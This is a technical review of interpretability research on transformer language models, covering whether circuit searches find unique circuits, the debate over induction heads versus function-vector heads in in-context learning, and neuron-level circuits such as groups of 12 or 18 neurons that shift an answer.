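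The researchers then ran the search 20 times on the IOI task. The circuits had an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6 per cent. Together they used 7,382 edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

The circuits share 11 edges, whereas twenty random selections of edges, each as large as one of these circuits, would almost certainly have none in common. When the researchers ran the 11 shared edges alone, they got over 90 per cent of the prompts right. So the circuits have a common core that does most of the task as measured by accuracy. The overlap looks negligible because each circuit also has hundreds of other edges, which vary from run to run.

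The model's accuracy without each circuit also suggests that A and B are not independent. B can do the task perfectly by itself, and removing A removes only 96 of B's edges, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46.2 per cent. Either B depends on the edges it shares with A, or the remaining edges outside B interfere with it. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where two paths both reached the output through component R.

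### Other search methods

The researchers also tested whether other methods give one stable circuit. ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced, works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Within a layer, it goes through the attention heads in numerical order. The numbers are arbitrary, since the heads of a layer run in parallel, so the researchers shuffled them:

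| Ablation | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |

As in the two-path model, the order matters wherever two paths can replace each other. Even so, about half of the average circuit was the same in every run under resampling, but only about a seventh was under zero ablation.

EAP, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge at once, has no such order. The researchers changed only the names in the IOI prompts, for example replacing John and Mary with Bob and Alice. This should not affect how the model solves the task, but EAP found different circuits, which overlapped less when it could keep more edges. But EAP's circuits did relatively poorly on the task, so they are weaker evidence about the model than the circuits with near-perfect accuracy.

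### The three-edge circuit

Starting from the 11 shared edges, the researchers looked for the smallest set that could still do the task. They found three edges that form a single path:

input → first MLP block → head 10.7 → output

The middle edge leads to the head's value input, which determines what the head writes. The circuit has no edges to the query and key inputs, which determine where the head attends. With only these three edges, the model chose the right name on 86.7 per cent of prompts. The researchers then removed the same edges from the full model and left all the others in place:

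| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing any one of the edges hardly affects the model, which the researchers take as evidence that no edge is indispensable. But removing any two makes it output the wrong name on more than two thirds of the prompts, even though about 32,000 other edges still work. Guessing would be wrong on half the prompts, so the damaged model is biased towards the wrong name.

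The three edges lie on one path and are not alternative routes, even though this result looks like the either-or redundancy of the two-path model. Removing any one edge already breaks the path, so the further damage from removing a second must involve other paths through the same components. For instance, the first MLP block also receives input from attention heads in its own layer, and head 10.7 also sends output to later components. This still does not explain why all three pairs have almost the same effect.

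Accuracy may not reveal the full explanation, because removing one edge could greatly reduce the margin without making it negative, which would leave accuracy unchanged. Measuring the margin after each removal would show whether the first removal was harmless.

Head 10.7 is a surprising choice because it is the copy suppression head, which normally lowers the right name's score. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then lower each name's score according to how often the name occurs. John occurs twice and Mary once, so Mary's score would end up higher.

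This explanation is an inference from the wiring, not an experimental result. If it is right, the circuit gets the answer by using a component in a way the intact model does not.

The three edges did seem indispensable as a group. Removing them cut the average accuracy of the 20 circuits to 52.3 per cent, and when the researchers excluded them from the search, DiscoGP found no circuit above 80 per cent. The researchers then split the task by the order of the names. One half had prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the other had prompts that began "When John and Mary". For each half, DiscoGP found sparse, accurate circuits without the three edges. The researchers conclude that these edges are indispensable only when IOI is treated as a single task.

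However, the split also makes the task easier. In the first half, the answer is always the first name in the prompt, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit could therefore succeed by tracking position, without detecting which name occurs twice. Such a circuit would not be another way of doing the original task.

### The subset-sum argument

The researchers also explain mathematically why a model should have many circuits for one task. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt, regardless of the other edges. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions, and different sets of edges can have the same sum. For example, if four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, the pair contributing 1 and 4 has the same effect as the pair contributing 2 and 3, although the two pairs share no edges.

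In general, a model with E edges has C(E, s) circuits of s edges, where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from E. To compare them, record m logits on each of N prompts, so that each circuit is a point in a space of D = N × m dimensions. If no edge changes any logit by more than B, every circuit's total lies between −sB and sB in each dimension. Dividing each dimension into intervals of width δ gives at most

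K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

cells. If C(E, s) is larger than K, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, and their logits differ by at most δ. If there are sufficiently more circuits than cells, two circuits in one cell must also have a low overlap.

Finally, if the logit of the model's preferred answer leads by at least γ on every prompt, changing each logit by less than γ/2 cannot change the answer. Two circuits whose logits are that close to the model's therefore both have perfect accuracy.

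The argument depends on strong assumptions. It leaves out LayerNorm and treats contributions as additive, which is at best an approximation for small changes. But the circuits in the experiments leave out over 95 per cent of the edges, and the name movers in the IOI circuit showed that the effects of removals need not add up. The counting also proves only that two circuits resemble each other. It is a separate assumption that they resemble the full model, and both could be wrong in the same way.

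The proof's counting condition also fails for GPT-2 small with a test set of ordinary size. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and MLP block, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. Each dimension has at least two intervals, so K is at least 2^D. Even if one recorded only the margin for each prompt, 156 prompts would make K at least as large as the total number of circuits. The proof then does not guarantee that similar circuits exist, but they still can, so the circuit is not necessarily unique.

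The argument is still useful as an intuition. Each additional prompt or logit that a circuit must match makes it less likely to pass by chance, so a stricter test should leave fewer alternative circuits.

### Accuracy and the full distribution

Accuracy is a lenient test because it depends only on which of two names scores higher. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 60 per cent and "John" 2 per cent, while a circuit gives them 0.02 and 0.01 per cent and gives "the" a much higher probability. The circuit counts as correct, although its predictions are very different from the model's.

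The researchers compared a strict and a lenient objective using the search method from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which also trains a switch for each edge but replaces the missing signals with patched ones. Its original objective is to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, as measured by KL divergence. They repeated the search from different random starting points with this objective and with one that considers only the task's answers:

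| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task answers | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI | Full distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | Task answers | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | Full distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Matching the full distribution made the circuits much more alike. In the IOI case, all the circuits shared 226 edges, almost half the number in the average circuit.

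The researchers interpret this stability as only apparent, because the stricter objective retains edges that the model needs for its general output but not for the task. Yu and colleagues likewise object that KL divergence penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. This objection is reasonable if the circuit only has to explain how the model could choose between two names. If it is supposed to explain how the model actually does so, it is relevant to require that the circuit reproduce more of the model's output, and the results show that many alternative circuits fail this requirement. Some alternatives remain, since an overlap of 0.340 is still low for circuits that are supposed to be the same.

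KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of circuit quality. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods, using resampling ablation. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower (better) KL divergence agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts.

The idea that the search objective selects among several good solutions predates this dispute. *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (2022) found that different objectives produced subnetworks with different structures in BERT, an earlier language model. The paper suggested that good subnetworks might lie in several disjoint regions, and that each search method tends to find a different one.

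### Finding a circuit or building one

Choosing which of 32,000 edges to keep is also a form of training, so the search may build a new mechanism from the model's parts instead of finding one the model already uses. The three-edge circuit may be an example, if it works as its wiring suggests.

Research on untrained networks shows that a search for a circuit can create one. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) showed that networks with random weights contain subnetworks that perform well without any change to the weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues did the same for translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021). By choosing which random weights to use, they reached a score of 29.45 on a standard translation test. With word embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens) from a trained model, the score rose to 34.14, or 98 per cent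 of a small trained transformer's. The random weights contained no learned translation mechanism, so the search must have created one.

These searches selected individual weights, which gives far more freedom than selecting edges. A closer comparison comes from Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They searched for groups of neurons in BERT that could do three language tasks, then repeated the search after replacing some or all of the trained weights with random ones:

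| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names of people and places | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The scores are out of 100. The search did best on the trained model, so it detects something the model learned in training. But an accuracy of 87.5 per cent on parts of speech would look impressive without the comparison to random layers. Part of that score comes from the embeddings, since many words have one usual part of speech, and part comes from an output layer that Cao and colleagues trained for each task. They also found that the selected weights were concentrated in particular layers of the trained model but spread evenly through the random one. Where a circuit is located may therefore help distinguish a learned mechanism from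 a constructed one even when accuracy can't.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons as a general safeguard. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find responses to photographs in a dead salmon. A search that also finds good circuits in a randomised network has the same problem. *Break It Down* (2023) had already included this control. It repeated its search on untrained models because success there would mean that the subnetworks were weak evidence of what the trained model had learned.

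*All Circuits Lead to Rome* does not report such a control, so it is unclear how many nearly disjoint circuits the same search would find in an untrained GPT-2. The result would matter most for the circuits with around 1,000 edges, because the three-edge circuit leaves much less room for fitting. There are only about 2^42 ways to choose three edges, too few for one of them to get 86.7 per cent of several hundred prompts right by luck, so the three-edge circuit must use something the model learned, even if the model normally uses it differently.

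The kind of ablation can also favour constructed circuits. When Geng and colleagues compared edited versions of the greater-than circuit, the worse version had the better KL divergence in 4.4 per cent of pairs under resampling but in 53.4 per cent under zero ablation. In another experiment, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 cases where it had persisted. A high score under zero ablation may thus partly reflect how well a circuit works when signals are missing. This cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the Edge Pruning circuits also had low overlap without zero ablation.

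Other evidence suggests that searches can find existing mechanisms. For the greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and Conmy and colleagues report that earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. A search that assembled any working circuit would be unlikely to select only edges that researchers had already found.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that circuit discovery is still valid despite its results. It holds that the circuits are meaningful and have a real causal role, but that each is only one of many ways the model can do the task. It also argues that these circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads or the Hydra effect, which appear after an ablation. The experiments support the claim that there are many ways to do the task better than the claim that the model normally uses them. Running a circuit alone shows that it can produce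 the answer, but not that the intact model produces the answer that way.

It is still plausible that parallel mechanisms operate when the model runs normally. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways produced the answer at the same time. They also distinguish whether two circuits look different from whether they compute different things, which can't be determined from edge overlap.

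How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, any of several circuits may be good enough to predict or control a model's behaviour. But two circuits that agree on the test prompts can still disagree on others, so a researcher who relies on one has to test it on the prompts and interventions that matter for their purpose.

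## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

The circuits discussed so far each explain a narrow task. A much broader claim is that one kind of attention head, the induction head, accounts for most of a language model's in-context learning. In-context learning is the ability to use what is in the prompt, such as an unfamiliar name or a few worked examples, without changing the model's weights. Researchers disagree about this claim, partly because they measure in-context learning differently and partly because the heads they ablate can have more than one function.

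### How an induction head works

In the IOI circuit, induction heads help mark a name as repeated, but their usual effect is to continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "red kite" and later "red" again. Two heads in different layers together predict "kite":

1. A previous token head copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "kite" then holds the information that "red" came before it.
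2. At the second "red", the induction head searches for a position that follows an earlier "red". It attends to "kite" (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

Induction heads follow the general rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule works for any tokens, so researchers can find these heads by running a model on a random sequence that repeats.

### The case for induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. The proposal included a looser rule than literal copying, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one. This looser rule could cover tasks such as translation.

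They measured in-context learning by the model's loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that learns from its context should have a lower loss late in a text than early on, so they compared the 50th and 500th tokens:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

The name and the sign come from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token a probability about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

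Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and gave six arguments:

1. **Timing.** In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. Neither happened in one-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in sequence.
2. **Architecture.** The researchers changed the attention heads so that a single layer could perform induction. One-layer models then improved too, and two-layer models improved earlier than before.
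3. **Ablation.** In small models without MLP blocks, ablating heads one at a time showed that almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads.
4. **Generality.** In the largest model, some heads that copy random sequences also did more abstract matching. Given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on the categories of the two words, one head placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.
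5. **Mechanism.** In a small model without MLP blocks, the researchers could read the induction rule from the weights, and a head that follows this rule should improve later predictions.
6. **Continuity.** Large models showed the same pattern during training as small ones, so the simplest explanation is that they use the same mechanism.

The causal evidence comes from models with at most six layers. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for large models and described their case there as preliminary and indirect. They also pointed out a possible confound in the timing argument. A model may first learn to combine heads across layers at the same moment in training, which could produce induction heads and several other mechanisms at once.

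They also found that, after the early jump, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models are much better at learning tasks from examples, so this finding suggests a problem with the measure.

### Lower loss is not the same as learning a task

"In-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few worked examples and the model must answer a new case. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should continue with "Cairo". The model cannot copy this answer because it does not appear in the prompt. The token-loss difference, by contrast, rises whenever a model gets better at predicting repeated names and phrases, which are common in ordinary text.

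Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separated copying from in-context learning by training a 1-billion-parameter model without the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. These made up 31.7 per cent of the training tokens, and leaving out their loss removed most of the training pressure to learn copying. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than that of a normally trained model.

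Leaving out so many tokens could have harmed the model in other ways, so the researchers also trained a control with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 training steps, the control repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the normally trained model and 13.3 per cent for the model trained without copying.

They then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that require new answers, such as translating words or naming capitals:

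| | Normal training | Training without copying |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Prompts whose examples never contain the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second row is necessary because some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right answer often appears in the examples. On three tasks about whole sentences, the normal model's accuracy fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent when the examples no longer contained the answer. Few-shot accuracy can therefore come partly from copying.

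The token-loss difference rose suddenly in the normal model and appeared to get worse in the other, although both were about equally good at the few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues computed this difference only from tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly.

This is strong evidence that the original measure mainly tracks copying. The evidence that few-shot learning does not need induction heads is weaker, because the altered training reduced their number and strength but did not eliminate them. The models also performed poorly on the tasks, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind.

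### Heads that carry a summary of the task

The other confound concerns which heads a researcher ablates. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, called a function vector. Adding this vector while the model processes a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task, such as giving the opposite of a word.

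To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is. They then patch in one head's average output from intact prompts for the same task:

function-vector score = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, ā is the average output of head a on intact prompts, and f(…)[y] is the model's output for the right answer y. The score is high if the head's usual output helps restore the right answer.

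Yin and Steinhardt gave every attention head in 12 models both this score and an induction score. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families and had 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The induction score was the share of a head's attention on the token that induction would predict, averaged over 1,000 random sequences, each repeated once.

Induction heads (the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score) and function-vector heads (the top 2 per cent by function-vector score) had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But in most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. An experiment that ablates induction heads may therefore also remove a good part of the function-vector mechanism.

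### Ablation with overlapping heads excluded

Yin and Steinhardt first ranked heads by induction score and by function-vector score, then mean-ablated the top 1 to 20 per cent of each ranking, without excluding heads that ranked high on both. They measured accuracy with ten examples per prompt on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to identify function-vector heads. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, as earlier studies had found. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it even more, especially in the larger models.

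They then repeated the experiment with exclusion. When they ablated induction heads, they skipped any that were among the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and vice versa:

| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, with the top function-vector heads kept | Little effect, similar to random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
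| Function-vector heads, with the top induction heads kept | Large fall, especially in larger models | Smaller effect in the same models |

Most of the earlier damage to few-shot accuracy thus came from a minority of heads with high scores on both measures. The results held under zero ablation and when the researchers replaced a head's output with that of a randomly chosen head. In the smallest model, however, both kinds of head mattered about equally, which may explain why early work on small models gave induction heads such a large role.

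The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. A head gets a high function-vector score by raising the probability of the right answer in few-shot prompts, while its induction score depends only on where it attends in random text. Heads with high function-vector scores are therefore likely to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Testing on new tasks guards against selecting heads that suit particular tasks, but it does not remove this advantage.

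Excluding the overlapping heads also doesn't show what they do. Ablating one removes everything it contributes, so the experiment cannot show whether the model was using the head's induction behaviour, its summary of the task or both.

### From induction head to function-vector head

The overlap may arise during training. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores started with high induction scores, which then declined. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

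They suggest that induction is a simple early mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which later replaces it. Consistent with this, few-shot accuracy begins to rise when induction heads appear, well before function-vector heads do. However, some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs throughout, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention spreads over more uses. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because function-vector heads that show little induction behaviour also matter a great deal for accuracy.

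One proposed test is to suppress induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, and function-vector heads still formed and mattered for the few-shot tasks. So induction heads are probably not needed in their usual number or strength, although the weaker ones that remained could still have helped.

### Evidence that induction heads matter

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, which appeared seven months before Yin and Steinhardt's paper, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also measured few-shot accuracy, but in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar". In others, it had to label word pairs by their categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

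They mean-ablated the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers, so a difference could not come merely from the layers involved. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B:

| Task | Full model | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
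| Nested letters, 10 examples | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the first three tasks and 25 per cent on the last. Removing about ten of the model's 1,024 heads therefore destroyed most of its ability to recognise repeated letters. The effects in InternLM2-20B were mostly smaller but in the same direction. Ablating induction heads also reduced how much examples in the prompt helped on most of the ordinary language tasks tested, such as judging whether a sentence is subjective.

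Crosbie and Shutova did not control for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. They selected heads by prefix matching alone, and their random heads would rarely have had high function-vector scores. The large drops could therefore come partly from heads that are of both types.

In a second experiment, the researchers targeted the induction behaviour more directly by blocking only the heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, rather than ablating the heads entirely. For example, the colon before the missing answer could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in 1 per cent of heads reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3 per cent, nearly as low as full ablation did. In InternLM2-20B, it often hurt performance more than full ablation.

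This result supports the induction account but does not rule out the function-vector account. Function-vector heads may need to read the same labels to work out the task, so blocking attention to the labels could disrupt them too. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that candidate function-vector heads that support the right answer give the example labels 34 to 52 per cent of their attention.

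Experiments on synthetic sequences provide similar evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports that zero-ablating all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds had little effect, but this control does not separate the two mechanisms either.

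The choice of task could explain much of the disagreement. In the letter and word-pair tasks, every possible label appears among the examples, so a model can succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label. This is the looser kind of induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed. Many of the tasks in Yin and Steinhardt's average require an answer, such as a translation, that does not appear in the examples. Repeating the letter and word-pair experiments with the top function-vector heads left intact would show how much of the effect is due to induction.

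### Function-vector heads that oppose the answer

Some function-vector heads lower the model's accuracy. Wang selected heads in three Pythia models by how strongly their contributions depended on the example labels. In one task, the model had to infer a rule such as "answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7". Some heads, called writers, supported the right label, while others, called cancellers, opposed it. Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

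In the 410-million-parameter model, removing the writers lowered the margin by 0.25 on one task, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. A researcher who ablated only the whole group could have concluded that these heads had no role. Yin and Steinhardt's result for induction heads may have the same limitation, because a group with little net effect can contain heads with large opposing effects.

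The roles also depend on the task. One group that opposed the right label under a numerical rule supported the right answer when the same model had to give the opposites of words. The models were not very good at the numerical tasks, though. Removing the cancellers in the example above raised accuracy on a two-label task from 54.6 to only 61.4 per cent.

### Moving a head's state to another prompt

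If a head carries a summary of the task, moving that summary into another prompt should change what the model does there. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried this with heads that had passed several weaker tests. Ablating them hurt performance on one type of prompt more than on others, and a simple classifier could read task information from their activations. Restoring an ablated head's original activation in the same prompt recovered most of the lost performance.

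The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five types of prompt: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and times. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type. In this test, Quirke copied a head's activation from a source prompt into a target prompt that required a different operation, then checked whether the model switched to the source's operation.

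An apparent switch can have other causes, so the study included several controls:

- In a same-computation control, both prompts require the same operation, so there is no new operation to transfer.
- In a same-answer control, the prompts require different operations but have the same answer, so a similar effect would point to the answer or general context.
- In a same-prompt control, the target receives its own activation, which should change nothing.
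- A random change of matching size shows how much any disturbance would affect the output.

Head 0.0 in the Qwen model shows why these controls are necessary. On questions about clock times, restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the ablation damage. Moving its activation from an addition question to a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209. The rise was larger, at 1.338, when the source was also a subtraction question, so it isn't good evidence that the activation transferred addition. The scores of unrelated answers in the same format rose too, so the activation carried general information about the source prompt.

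Other heads failed in different ways:

| Model and prompt type | Head | Ablation damage repaired | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

On comparison prompts, moving the activations of five heads in Mistral lowered the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first from 73.0 to 64.5 per cent. The same-answer control lowered it more, from 72.5 to 60.0 per cent, so this effect was not specific to the operation either. None of the heads in the study passed all four tests.

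A failed transfer could also mean that the method cannot detect a transferable state, so Quirke tried it where one was known to exist. Adding a function vector to Qwen prompts that did not specify a task raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 per cent. But the same vector never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation, and this second test is closer to what the head transfers attempted.

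The other positive control used tiny transformers trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact state that could override the requested operation. Transferring this state worked 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the best random control. The other two models did not develop such a state, so they could not be used to test the method.

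Both controls changed the residual stream, not the output of individual heads. They show that this kind of intervention can work, but not that it would detect an operation carried by an attention head in a large model. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the models lack a transferable state. Such a state could also be in MLP blocks or spread across many heads. The head-transfer results lack complete confidence intervals, and each prompt type had only 25 items.

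Function-vector scores are measured on prompts whose shuffled examples leave the task unclear, so a head can score high by supplying the missing information. A high score therefore does not show that the head could override a task the prompt already specifies.

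## Neuron groups that change the answer without carrying it

The attention heads Quirke studied passed ablation and restoration tests, but moving their activations to another prompt did not transfer the operation they seemed to carry. Single neurons can mislead researchers in a similar way. In 2026, several research groups argued that neurons are good units for circuits, and one demonstration changed a model's answer by removing just 18 neurons.

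### Circuits made of single neurons

An MLP block expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, then maps these back to the stream's size. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. One neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs, so many researchers considered neurons unsuitable for circuits. They trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into learned features that ideally stand for one concept each.

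Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give circuits as small as learned features do. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked neurons by estimated effect on the margin, kept the highest-ranked ones and mean-ablated the rest. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating these neurons did nearly as much damage as ablating all of them. (One neuron at two token positions counts twice.)

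Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. They used the coordinates of the MLP block's output as units instead of the activations inside the block, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. They also used a noisier gradient method.

Arora and colleagues' main score multiplies a slope by the difference between a neuron's activations on two prompts, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. A neuron that activates equally on both prompts gets a score of zero, however much the answer depends on it. Their version for unpaired prompts compares each activation with zero instead, so it can give such a neuron a nonzero score.

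Another task required finding the state a city is in and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons encoded steps such as the one from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

Cammarata makes a broader case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that about 90 per cent of these poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on the chosen thresholds. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

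A sparse set of neurons can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher may therefore be able to interpret each of these neurons but not attribute the answer to just a few of them.

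### The Lion King example

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an example from Goodfire's essay of a small group of neurons that does change an answer. Given a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B outputs "Scar", the villain. Removing 18 neurons associated with the film changes the output to "Simba", the hero, and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

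The comparison shows that the 18 neurons matter more to this answer than typical neurons do. Yavuz points out that the essay does not report why the group has 18 members, what the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with, or whether a smaller group would be enough. To study such questions, Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, which is few enough to test them all.

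### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

The first study tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin between the right letter and the wrong one. The 12 neurons came from two layers, and Yavuz chose them based on the measured or estimated effect of setting them to zero. Yavuz made all interventions at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

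By the usual standards, the group did well. Zeroing it lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly to the effect of any subset. On ten new questions, zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24 per cent. Yavuz then gave the neurons their values from other capital questions:

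| Neurons | Replacement value | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 selected | Zero | 27% |
| 12 random | Zero | 0% |
| 12 selected | Another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 selected | Another question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| 12 selected | Average over other questions | 0% |

The last three rows are content-matched controls, which change only what differs between questions. If the neurons had carried the information that the answer was Paris, or even that it was "A", replacing it should have lowered the margin.

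The neurons' activations barely changed from question to question. The median size of an activation was 2.53, and the median deviation from a neuron's average on the other questions was 0.12. Zeroing a typical neuron therefore changed its activation by about 20 times its normal variation. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, replacing the values should change the margin by around 1 per cent, which fits the table.

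The group is a real counterpart to component D in the Colosseum example, which added the same amount on every prompt. But the group's contribution cannot be a fixed bonus for one letter, because that would help when "A" is right and hurt when "B" is right. The strongest neuron was the same for all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. The group probably supports a later computation that the model needs to answer by letter, but the experiment does not identify that computation.

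### Why random neurons could not reveal this
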